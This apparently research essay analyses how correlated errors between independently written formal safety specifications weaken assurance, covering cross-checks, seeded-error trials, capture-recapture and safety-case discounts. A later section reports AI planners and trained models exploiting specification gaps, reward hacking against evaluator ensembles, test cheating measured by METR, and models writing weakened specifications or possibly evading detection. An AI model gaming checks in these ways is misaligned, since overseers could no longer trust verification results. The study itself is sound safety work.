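A human team and a model-assisted team may be less independent than they seem if both use the same AI assistant. Suppose Team A writes every formula by hand but first asks the assistant which hazards to consider, while Team B has it draft the whole specification. If the assistant leaves out broken cables, both teams may well miss the corresponding requirement, even if they never communicate. The assistant then has the same effect as a shared hazard analysis, but its influence won't appear in a record of contact between the teams.

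Using the assistant to review both specifications creates a similar problem. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

A project could keep more of the human team's independence by having that team, Team A, finish its hazard list and a complete draft before consulting any AI system. Team A would also keep the dated draft, so that if it later consulted an AI system and removed a clause, the assessor could see what had changed and ask why.

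### What evidence could the teams offer?

Separation records should therefore list not only meetings and emails but also the documents each team read, the questions it asked and the answers it received, the libraries it imported, and the AI models it used, with their versions and prompts. Such records can reveal a common source that undermines the claim of independence, but finding none doesn't prove the claim, because the records don't capture shared education and habits.

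A *seeded-error trial* tests whether a mistake in a shared source spreads to both teams. On a practice task, the organisers remove a known hazard from the hazard analysis and give the document to both teams. Over many such tasks, they count how often Team B misses the hazard when Team A has missed it. The earlier calculation assumed that each team had a 90% chance of missing a hazard that the analysis omitted. A trial could replace that assumption with a measurement, though the measurement would apply only to omissions like those the organisers made.

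Organisers can also seed errors into behaviour by changing a correct result to a wrong one and checking whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri describes how this exposed a gap that expert reviewers had missed. They had labelled a specification for finding the elements common to two lists as "strong", but it always accepted an empty list as the result. To look for shared gaps, organisers would test both teams' specifications against the same unsafe behaviours and count the behaviours that both permit.

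The result depends on where the unsafe behaviours come from. Lahiri notes that seeded mistakes should resemble the ones people and AI systems naturally make. Dai and colleagues tested their specifications on LiveCodeBench with 2,587 faulty programs. Of these, 1,618 were real wrong submissions and the rest were variants written by another AI model. For safety specifications, records of real accidents and near misses would correspond to the real submissions. Invented hazards are useful too, but their inventors may overlook the same things the teams do.

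The most direct evidence would be how often the same teams, or very similar ones, had made the same errors on comparable tasks, but an assessor would need a lot of it. Suppose each team normally misses 1 unsafe behaviour in 100, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that Team B's chance of missing one is no more than 2 in 100 when Team A has missed it. The assessor would need to check about 150 of Team A's known errors and find that Team B shared none of them. At five errors per specification, that would take 30 previous projects.

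Those 30 projects could still give a misleading result. Shared errors produce no disagreement between the teams, so past records will tend to undercount them unless someone outside both teams checked for them.

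## What does agreement between specifications prove?

Few projects will have 30 earlier ones to learn from, but any project with two authoring teams can compare their specifications. If the specifications disagree, somebody has made a mistake or left something undecided. How much weight an assessor should give agreement as evidence that both are right depends on how the teams compared them and how often two teams make the same mistake.

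### How a cross-check works

Suppose two teams specify a robot that collects and delivers objects, an example adapted from Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Team A requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. Team B also requires the robot not to pick up anything else in the meantime. With $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next moment" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until", they write:

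$$\varphi_A = \mathbf{G}\,(\textit{pickup} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{deliver})$$

$$\varphi_B = \mathbf{G}\,(\textit{pickup} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(\neg\textit{pickup}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{deliver}))$$

Specifications can be compared only if their formulas refer to the same things. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had pairs of language models separately formalise the numerical eligibility criteria of clinical trials. Both models had to use variable names from a fixed list, and any other name was recorded in a separate report rather than being discarded. Specification teams should keep a similar report, because a quantity that only one team mentions may be the comparison's most valuable finding.

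But the teams should keep their assumptions separate. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a tool that checks AI-written designs and code against two separately written formal readings of each requirement. An early version pooled the assumptions behind the two readings before comparing the readings. All the false certificates that version issued occurred because an assumption from one reading hid a disagreement between the two.

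To test whether two formulas are equivalent, a computer can convert each into an automaton, a simple machine that steps through a run one moment at a time and then accepts or rejects it. The computer then searches for a run that only one of the automata accepts. If a complete search finds none, the formulas are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, the same search returns a run that only one of them permits. Here it could return *pickup, pickup, deliver*, which Team A permits and Team B forbids. One of Roy and Huang's procedures always returns a shortest such run, which is easier for people to judge.

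The teams can search all conceivable runs or only those the world model allows. Restricting the search saves people from judging impossible cases, but the model may be wrong about what is impossible. If the model assumes the alarm always works, as in the earlier battery example, only the unrestricted search can produce a run with a fire and no alarm. Both searches are therefore worth doing.

**Someone who knows the intent** should judge the run without knowing which team's specification permits it. Lahiri reports a small study in which 15 professional developers evaluated AI-written code. They were correct 40% of the time on their own and 84% of the time with a tool that showed them inputs on which candidate programs differed, so even with help they failed about one time in six. They could also answer "undefined", and someone judging specifications needs that option too.

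If the robot's owner rejects the run, Team A corrects its formula. The teams then have to compare formulas again, because the correction may be wrong and the formulas may differ elsewhere. This need not take long. Roy and Huang's program searched for the right formula among as many as 5.1 million candidates, and after ten initial examples it needed only about six more answers on average. But those answers came from a simulation that never made a mistake, and the right formula was always among the candidates. A real adjudicator can be wrong, and the right specification may need a variable that neither team has.

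### What can a comparison establish?

Let $I$ be the set of runs that the people responsible would accept, and treat each specification as the set of runs it permits. Write $\triangle$ for the symmetric difference of two sets, meaning everything that belongs to exactly one of them. The two teams' errors are then $E_A = \varphi_A \triangle I$ and $E_B = \varphi_B \triangle I$. Nobody has $I$ in a form that a computer can use, so the comparison yields only

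$$\varphi_A \triangle \varphi_B = E_A \triangle E_B.$$

Exactly one team has made an error on each run in this set. If the set is empty, the teams have made exactly the same errors. They may have made none, or they may both permit the same thousand dangerous runs.

This reasoning requires a single, determinate $I$. Shashank gives an example where there isn't one. A shop wants free shipping on orders of \$50 or more, and wants the total charge never to fall when a customer adds an item. These rules conflict, because a \$49.99 basket costs \$54.98 with shipping, while a \$50.00 basket costs \$50.00. Three language models identified the conflict, and each resolved it differently. The shop had asked for something impossible, so their disagreement did not show that any of them had misread the request. The people responsible then have to decide how to resolve the conflict, and if several groups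 are involved, the decision may be political. Ammann wants ARIA's programme to develop ways for such groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and bargain over specifications.

Agreement can also hide a conflict between requirements. Shashank planted one such conflict in each of ten coding tasks, including the shop's. In the nine tasks other than the shop's, all three models resolved the conflict the same way, so comparing their programs would not have revealed it. The tool tested whether the requirements could hold together and found nine of the ten conflicts before any code existed. It still issued three false certificates, all on one task, where both formal readings and all three models had resolved an ambiguity the same way.

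Comparison can expose most errors when few are shared. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 programs, fewer than 12% of which were positively correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

### How much confidence does agreement add?

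Suppose each team gets a given clause right with probability 0.7. If both get it wrong, they make the same misreading 60% of the time and different ones otherwise. If the teams' correctness is independent, both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. They therefore share a misreading with probability $0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.054$, and

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.054} \approx 0.90.$$

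Now suppose the correlation between the teams' correctness is 0.5. Both are right with probability 0.595 and both are wrong with probability 0.195. The probability of a shared misreading rises to 0.117, and confidence after agreement is only $0.595/0.712$, or about 0.84.

The table shows how this figure depends on the two assumptions.

| Correlation between the teams' correctness | 60% of double errors are the same misreading | All double errors are the same misreading |
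|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, agreement leaves the original 0.7 unchanged. The right-hand column also applies whenever the teams compare verdicts on a single run instead of whole clauses, because two wrong verdicts on the same run must be identical.

The 60% figure is an assumption and may be too pessimistic. Dai and colleagues found 25% on their simpler programming tasks. With that figure and a correlation of 0.5, confidence after agreement would be 0.92.

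Correlation, like the rate of shared errors, matters far more when the teams are good. If each team is right 99% of the time and the other assumptions stay the same, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that they are wrong when they agree from 0.006% to 0.3%.

An assessor can't infer how accurate the teams are from how often they agree. In Maji's experiment, two copies of the same model agreed on 59.3% of the documents and directly contradicted each other on 26.4%. On the remaining 14.3%, one copy left out something that the other included. Maji had told one copy to read the text literally and the other to infer what the clinicians meant, which probably caused some of the disagreement. If each copy's chance of being right didn't depend on whether the other was right, and the two gave the same answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, each could have been right 74% of the time. But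 under the same assumptions, they would agree just as often if both were almost always wrong. Maji had no reference answers to show how often the copies were right.

A badly designed comparison can produce a high rate of agreement. When Maji gave both models a list of facts already extracted from each document, the models agreed on the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases. In another case, one model passed the check by calling the other model's formula instead of writing its own.

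### What happens after the teams reconcile?

With the original figures and independent teams, about 54 clauses in 100 agree at the first comparison. If an adjudicator then settles all the others correctly, about five wrong clauses remain, or 12 if the correlation is 0.5. Both are far fewer than the 30 that one team would have left. But every remaining error is in a clause on which the teams agreed from the start, so the adjudicator had no reason to check it.

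The teams will now agree on all 100 clauses, but they reached only the first 54 agreements independently. The other 46 are only as reliable as the adjudicator's judgement. If Team A persuaded Team B to accept a mistake, the final comparison will show agreement on that clause too.

After reconciliation, the teams are no longer independent. They have read each other's clauses and heard the same answers, and may have adopted the same way of thinking about the problem. If the developer later changes the robot and both teams update their specifications, their agreement about the changes will be weaker evidence than their first agreement. An assessor should therefore base any calculation on the first drafts, and the developer may need a new team for a major revision.

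### Can the teams estimate what both missed?

Before they write any formulas, the teams may each list the hazards that the specification must cover. Ecologists have a method, called *capture–recapture*, that seems to offer a way of counting the hazards on neither list. They catch and mark $n_1$ animals, release them, and later catch $n_2$, of which $m$ have marks. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole population, so the population is about

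$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For hazards, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of hazards on both.

Suppose there are 56 hazards. Sixteen are easy, and each team finds any one of them with probability 0.95. The other 40 are hard, and each team finds any one of them with probability 0.1. On average, each team lists 19.2 hazards, 14.84 of which are on both lists, so together they find about 24. The formula gives

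$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{19.2 \times 19.2}{14.84} \approx 25.$$

The teams would conclude that they had missed about one hazard, when they had actually missed 32.

The lists overlap heavily because both teams find the easy hazards, and this overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many hazards remain. If $p$ is the probability that a team finds a given hazard, the estimated total is roughly $N(E[p])^2/E[p^2]$. This is below the true total $N$ whenever $p$ varies between hazards, for the same reason that authors share more errors than independence predicts. Adding a thousand hazards that neither team could find would leave the estimate at 25.

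Teams with very different methods can cause the opposite error, because their lists may overlap less than chance would predict, which makes the estimate of missing hazards too high. A high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking, but nobody should be reassured by a low one.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports a test of this method on requirements documents whose defects the experimenters already knew. Software professionals at NASA searched the documents separately. The method usually underestimated the number of defects, and no version of it was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. For some of the documents, the known defects were those found during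 later development, so any that nobody ever noticed would make the true underestimate larger.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining defects, and proposed a correction based on experience. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommend a model that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Few developers will pay for four teams to write specifications, but they could ask four or more people to list hazards separately, which is much cheaper.

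### Two checks that agreed on the wrong number

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* shows how agreement can mislead. In August 2026, a data pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted seven kinds of discrepancy between them. It computed each count twice, in Python from the source files and by querying a database built from those files. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong.

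The largest error concerned objects that one catalogue recorded as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both methods found 932 of them, but the author's best later figure is 220. One catalogue gives each record a code for the event that ended it. Both methods imported the same constants, which listed the codes meaning "gone", and treated every other code as "still in orbit", including the one for docking. For example, that catalogue's record for Gemini 8 ended when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. The pipeline counted this as a contradiction, though both catalogues were right.

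Three checks against the sources exposed the errors:

- The author read the catalogue's own definitions of its codes, which the pipeline's builders had guessed from the data.
- Sorting 769 unexplained disagreements into groups showed that 500 of them paired a docking or attachment with a landing or impact.
- The author also checked whether one catalogue really had no way to record lost tracking, as the first analysis had implied. It did have one, and had used it for ten of the 1,104 objects in that count.

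The third wrong count included 278 objects as missing from a catalogue because the pipeline had never downloaded the file that listed them.

The first correction reduced the figure from 932 to 261, but it was also wrong because it treated every explosion and collision as the end of an object, although the catalogue lists later phases for many of the objects involved. The author had automated the checks by then, but none of them flagged the mistake. One displayed evidence of the mistake in a table, which the author took as confirmation that the correction was right. The mistake was found by reading the definitions line by line and then checking each object's history in a file the pipeline had never used.

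The author then gave three AI models the faulty code and asked each for a second way to compute the count. In some trials, the author asked for an independent method or forbade sharing code. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932. When the author supplied the catalogue's definitions, 29 of 30 programs still returned 932.

The result comes from a single pipeline with no formal specifications, so applying it to authoring teams is an inference. But it supports keeping the first drafts separate, because a second author who has seen the first author's work may repeat its mistake even when rewriting every line.

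### What should accompany the comparison?

A cross-check shows only the runs on which the specifications differ, so somebody also has to look for errors where the specifications agree, preferably by methods that don't depend on the teams' shared assumptions. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show that the value of combining methods depends on how well each one works and how dependent they are on one another.

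One check compares a formal specification with the written requirement it is meant to capture. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool in which one AI model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and another model compares that translation with the requirement without seeing the specification. This could catch a misreading that both teams made, but not a hazard that the requirement leaves out.

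*Scenario review* can go further. Before seeing either specification, people who operate similar systems describe situations and say what should happen in each. The teams then check whether both specifications match these answers. Roy and Huang's results bound the remaining error if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations in use. With 300 scenarios and no mistaken verdict, an assessor can be 95% confident that the specification misjudges no more than 1% of situations. But lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million scenarios, so reviewers should deliberately include rare and dangerous ones.

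Domain experts should also see runs that both specifications permit. Shashank's tool can help choose them. It looks for pairs of permitted runs with the same history after which the system acts differently, and an expert can say whether both are acceptable. It also makes small changes to a design and reports those that no requirement rules out. An expert who sees that the robot is allowed to drop an object halfway and return for it later might realise that nobody had required it to keep holding the object.

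Incident records can supply situations that neither team imagined, but not kinds of accident that have never happened. The teams can turn each past accident into a run and check that both specifications forbid it. The developer could also withhold some records from both teams until they have finished their drafts, then use those accidents to count shared gaps, as with seeded errors.

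## Does the argument hold when the AI searches for gaps?

Scenario sampling, like most of the calculations so far, assumes that situations arise from a demand profile, so a gap does harm only as often as situations happen to fall into it. A capable planner instead generates many possible plans, discards those that fail the check, and carries out the remaining plan that scores best on its task.

Suppose the battery's controller earns money by trading electricity and can put the alarm into a test mode in which it cannot sound. Both teams' formulas specify what must happen after an alarm, but neither covers the test mode. If technicians ran tests at random times, a test would rarely coincide with overheating. But a planner that ranks schedules by profit may, without any intention of starting a fire, choose to run the test while the battery is charging hardest, because no alarm can then interrupt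 the charging. The verifier will correctly certify that such a schedule satisfies both formulas.

Even if gaps are very rare, a planner that compares enough plans can end up choosing an unsafe one most of the time. Suppose one plan in a million is unsafe but satisfies both specifications, and every such plan scores higher than any safe one. A planner that picks the best of 1,000 random plans will choose an unsafe one about 1 time in 1,000. If it compares a million plans, it will choose an unsafe one about 63% of the time, and with ten million it almost always will.

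The assumption that unsafe plans earn more than safe ones is often reasonable, since people seldom write a requirement unless obeying it means giving something up. A longer search doesn't favour unsafe plans when they earn no more than safe ones. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' behaviour, makes a similar distinction. A checker's errors average out over candidates produced without access to its score, but a single rare region of wrong scores can make the checker unusable once a search runs against it. The survey includes run-time gates, which decide whether a robot may act, among the checkers that face such a search.

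### How many unsafe plans get through?

Let $M$ be the number of unsafe plans, and suppose each of $n$ specifications wrongly permits any given one with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the system must satisfy all of them, the expected number of unsafe plans that pass is

$$M q^n.$$

The table uses illustrative values of $M = 10^9$ and $q = 10^{-3}$. The last column adds a gap that every author shares, which contains one unsafe plan in a million.

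| Specifications | Unsafe plans that pass, independent errors | With the shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Two independent specifications wrongly permit only one unsafe plan in a million, which would look excellent in a safety case. But out of a billion unsafe plans, 1,000 still pass, and the planner needs to find only one. Adding more independent specifications soon rules out these plans, but not the 1,000 in the gap that all the specifications share.

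$M$ can also grow very quickly. A controller that decides once a minute whether to charge has about a billion possible plans for half an hour and about $10^{18}$ for an hour. If most of these plans were unsafe, reducing the expected number of unsafe plans that pass to about one would take three independent specifications for the half hour and six for the hour.

Counting plans can exaggerate the danger, though, because one missing clause usually lets through a whole family of similar plans. Suppose the billion plans fall into 1,000 families of a million each, and each specification permits or forbids whole families. Two independent specifications still let through 1,000 unsafe plans on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that none pass and a 0.1% chance that a million do. As far as possible, an assessor should therefore count the distinct mistakes that authors could make rather than the plans.

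The earlier example of 500 unsafe behaviours suggests how much redundancy still helps against a search. One team's specification is more than 99% likely to contain at least one gap. If two teams make independent errors, the chance that they share at least one gap is about 5%. If all the errors fall on 25 hard behaviours, each of which a team misses 1 time in 5, the chance that two teams share a gap is 64%, and the chance that three teams all share one is 18%. Extra teams help considerably here, but only because no behaviour is so hard that every team misses it.

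### What happens when a measure becomes a target?

Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the AI system is good at planning.

Some of the research they cite concerns reward functions, which give an AI system a score to maximise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises two theoretical results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy reward that leaves out some of the features that matter can in some cases be arbitrarily bad. Skalse and colleagues showed that no non-trivial proxy can be guaranteed unhackable, whatever the environment and the true reward.

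Karwowski and colleagues then measured how often the problem arises. They trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

Their explanation is geometric. The behaviours a system can achieve form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. While training moves through the interior, improving a reasonable proxy also improves the true reward. When training reaches a face of the solid, it can continue only along that face, and the direction that still improves the proxy may reduce the true reward.

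A safety specification usually rules plans out instead of scoring them, but something similar seems likely to happen. A planner that maximises profit will tend to choose plans that only just meet the requirements that cost it most, and that is where a missing requirement will matter.

#### Several evaluators at once

Experiments with several AI evaluators more closely resemble the use of independently written specifications. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained language models against groups of reward models, AI models that score answers. The groups worked better than single reward models, especially when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training. But the language models could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

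In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics, rewarding it when evaluators from four model families judged its answers correct. The model's accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

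The reward was an average of the evaluators' log-probabilities, so a low score from one evaluator could not block an answer. Requiring a high score from every evaluator might have blocked some of the wrong answers, though not those that all four scored highly. Giving the evaluators the right answer to as few as 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse. This supports including some verdicts in a search that don't come from the specifications.

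Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why averaging has limits. If $J$ evaluators' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

As $J$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, the part that comes from shared error. Choosing the best of $K$ candidates then exploits whatever error remains. Afrin and Shihab show that the bound on the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate's quality grows as $\sqrt{\log K}$. Apart from a constant offset, searching a billion candidates instead of a thousand raises this bound by only about 73%.

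This slow growth depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A specification that only permits or forbids plans offers no comparable protection, because a plan that falls in a gap the specifications share will pass however dangerous it is.

### Do AI systems exploit faulty checks?

Recent AI systems have exploited faulty tests quite often. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed.

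The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take humans. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed various tests of AI agents. On matched tasks from one coding benchmark, they confirmed deliberate exploitation in 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that its later model Fable 5 passed. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and was zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the test configurations varied and may have given the models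 different opportunities to cheat.

They also describe a repair that blocked a known exploit but left the same protected information available by another route. One of seven new attempts found that route. Specification teams could easily make a similar mistake by adding a clause that forbids the one dangerous plan they have seen but not close variants of it.

Exploitation also varies greatly between models and settings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The difference may be partly because o3 could see the scoring function in the first set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining such rates or treating them as evidence of a general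 effect of model size.

Most of these checks were ordinary tests, so applying the results to formal specifications is an inference. But formal specifications do contain gaps that a search can find. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes earlier work in which a tool found ten specification errors in six systems verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each error let an incorrect program pass verification. The risk is greater if the AI system also writes the specification. As *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out, the proof then certifies whatever specification the model wrote, and models sometimes write weakened specifications.

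### Can developers relieve the pressure?

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimisation pressure stops once it does. This removes any reason to keep improving a safety score, but the battery's controller still has a profit to maximise. Its developer would have to limit that goal too, for example by setting a daily profit target and accepting the first plan that meets it.

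How much this helps depends on how hard the target is to reach. Suppose again that one plan in a million is unsafe but passes, that all such plans reach the target, and that the planner tries plans at random. If one safe plan in ten also reaches the target, the chance of accepting an unsafe plan is about 1 in 100,000. If only one safe plan in a million reaches it, the chance is about 1 in 2. A modest target therefore gives good protection, but an ambitious one restores most of the selection pressure toward unsafe plans that pass.

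#### Forbid more than necessary

A conservative specification leaves a margin for error. If the battery's cells become unstable at 55°C, a limit of 45°C allows for some mistakes about the threshold. But a temperature margin doesn't help when an alarm is in test mode. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that adding more prohibitions won't solve the general problem. A smart AI system that follows only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is.

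The post is mainly about AI systems that could run whole companies in unfamiliar conditions. In a narrow setting, the developer can instead permit only plans of a few well-understood kinds. If the battery may follow only approved schedules and can't change the alarm's settings, there are far fewer unsafe plans to find. With 1,000 such plans instead of a billion, two independent specifications would let through an average of only 0.001 unsafe plans.

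This caution will also make the system miss many good plans. Karwowski and colleagues tested a method that stops training on a proxy reward function before further optimisation could reduce the true reward. It prevented the decline every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The method also requires a bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, and specification writers have no such bound on their own mistakes.

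#### Plan for less time

Shorter deployments also reduce the number of possible plans. The once-a-minute controller has about a billion for half an hour but 1,024 for ten minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Karwowski and colleagues also found that the decline in true reward was less severe for agents that gave little weight to future rewards.

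However, three ten-minute plans in a row can produce any sequence that one half-hour plan can. If heat builds up gradually, each plan may satisfy its specification even though the three together damage the battery. Short deployments therefore work best when the specification carries information from one period to the next and the planner doesn't optimise across several periods.

#### Monitor the world model

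When a run-time monitor finds an error in the world model, a trustworthy backup can bring the system to a safe state. This is valuable because the plans that look best in a search will disproportionately be those whose results the model overestimates. The model may therefore err more often under the conditions a planner chooses than in ordinary operation, which would undermine the earlier guarantee of about 90% over 100,000 steps.

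But this kind of monitor won't detect a gap in the specification. If the model correctly predicts that the battery will resume charging before the operator clears the alarm, and Team A's formula permits this, the observations will match the predictions. Detecting the danger would require a separate check, such as a temperature limit that the planner cannot change.

#### Remove the incentive

The most direct remedy is a system with no incentive to go near a gap. Unsafe plans would then arise only by chance, and the demand-profile calculations would be much more relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues mention similar conservative requirements, such as having no incentive to influence any part of the external world. A battery-charging controller can't meet that requirement as it stands, because its job is to influence the battery. The developer could instead require it to have no incentive to influence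 the alarm, but such a requirement covers only the parts of the world that somebody thought to name, so it could have a gap too.

If an AI exploits no gaps during testing, that is only weak evidence that it has no incentive to search for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to exploit flaws in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. METR says that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

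People or other AI systems may also search for gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues expect many AI systems to face such deliberate attempts to defeat their safety measures. In cybersecurity, where ARIA now funds much of its work, an attacker can look for a gap that two specifications share, even if the protected system would never look for one.

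## How should a safety case discount for shared errors?

A safety case has to separate the probability that both specifications contain a gap from the rate at which that gap would cause harm. Suppose both battery teams now have the alarm's test mode on their hazard lists, and the world model can represent it, but each team has a 10% chance of writing formulas that still allow full-power charging during a test. That 10% is a judgement about a specification, whereas how often a test coincides with overheating depends on how people use the battery. Suppose the two coincide once in 100 years for each battery and start a fire.

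Suppose there is a 3.7% chance that both specifications contain the gap, and that the gap causes about one fire per 100 battery-years. Either all the batteries running under these specifications have the gap or none does, so an operator with 1,000 batteries faces a 3.7% chance of about ten fires a year from this cause and a 96.3% chance of none. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of one fire in about 2,700 battery-years, or 0.37 fires a year for this operator, but a regulator most needs to know about the 3.7% chance of ten fires a year.

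A second team makes the gap less likely, and operating experience is evidence about the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* how the two kinds of evidence combine. If all we know about a system is that it has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run another $n$ hours without failure is about even. If we were also 95% confident before the run that it had no faults, we can expect about $10n$ more hours without failure. In that case, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support a first deployment of 100,000 hours, and the record from that deployment could support a larger one.

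This works only if future use resembles past use, and a planner that searches for gaps it can exploit may prevent that. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that systems with machine-learning components may not qualify, because nobody understands them well enough to have the required prior confidence.

### The claim and its doubts

The safety case has to support the claim that the specification captures the intended safety. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method of building such claims from smaller ones while searching systematically for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false. An example would be a dangerous run that both specifications permit. An undercutting defeater suggests that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If both teams turned out to have asked the same AI assistant for hazards, their agreement would be weaker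 evidence, though both specifications might still be right.

We can divide the claim into four subclaims, all of which must hold:

| Subclaim | A doubt to answer | What a second team adds |
|---|---|---|
| The written intent is safe | Two seconds may be too long to keep charging | Little, since both teams start from it |
| The hazard list is complete for the stated use | The list may leave out a broken cable | Something, if the team does its own hazard analysis |
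| The world model can express every requirement | A fire with a dead alarm may look like a quiet day | Something, if the team has a say before the model exists |
| The formulas forbid every listed hazard | "Eventually" may allow a momentary stop | Most, because this is the work the teams do separately |

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish *verification*, which people can in principle do with perfect accuracy, from *validation*, which asks whether the requirements would make the system safe in its surroundings. They regard assumptions about the surroundings as often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system. The subclaims about intent, hazards and the world model all concern validation, and hiring a second team only to write formulas does almost nothing to check them.

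Each step in the argument can also have a *sideclaim*, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. When two teams each write a specification, the crucial sideclaim is that their errors are no more correlated than the calculation assumes. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such conditions are often the main source of residual doubt, so they want them written out.

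### Correlation and common causes

If the two teams' errors in the test-mode example were independent, both specifications would contain the gap with probability 1%. The simplest discount applies the earlier formula for correlated errors. With $p = 0.1$ and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3,

$$P(\text{both miss it}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.027 = 3.7\%.$$

Reliability engineers often use a *common-cause fraction* instead, which they call $\beta$. It is the share of one component's failures that come from causes that affect every component at once. If 30% of each team's errors have such causes,

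$$P(\text{both miss it}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.03 + 0.0049 \approx 3.5\%.$$

The two discounts give nearly the same result for two teams but different results when a third is added. In the common-cause calculation, a third team reduces only the 0.49% that comes from separate mistakes. The total falls to $0.03 + 0.07^3$, or 3.03%, and adding more teams cannot bring it below 3%.

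If the correlation between each pair of teams is 0.3, the chance that all three miss the hazard could be anything from zero to 3.7%. It is about 1.9% if the difficulty of hazards follows a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling unknown probabilities. An assessor who wants to credit a third team therefore needs evidence about errors that all three make, not just about errors shared by pairs.

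| Assumption about errors | Two teams miss the hazard | Three teams miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| Common-cause fraction of 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.03% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between each pair | 3.7% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Nothing known | 0 to 10% | 0 to 10% |

The common-cause calculation also gives a rule of thumb that a second team can reduce the probability of a gap by a factor of at most $1/\beta$, however careful the teams are, where $\beta$ is the fraction of errors that come from a common cause. With $\beta$ at 0.3, that factor is about 3.3. A project that wants a factor of 100 from its second team has to show that no more than one error in 100 comes from a common cause.

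#### Where could the numbers come from?

The 0.3 in these calculations is only an illustration. A project could estimate $\rho$ from seeded-error trials. To estimate $\beta$, it would have to trace each team's errors to their causes and count those that came from a shared document, tool or habit of thought. This takes more judgement, but it shows the project what to change.

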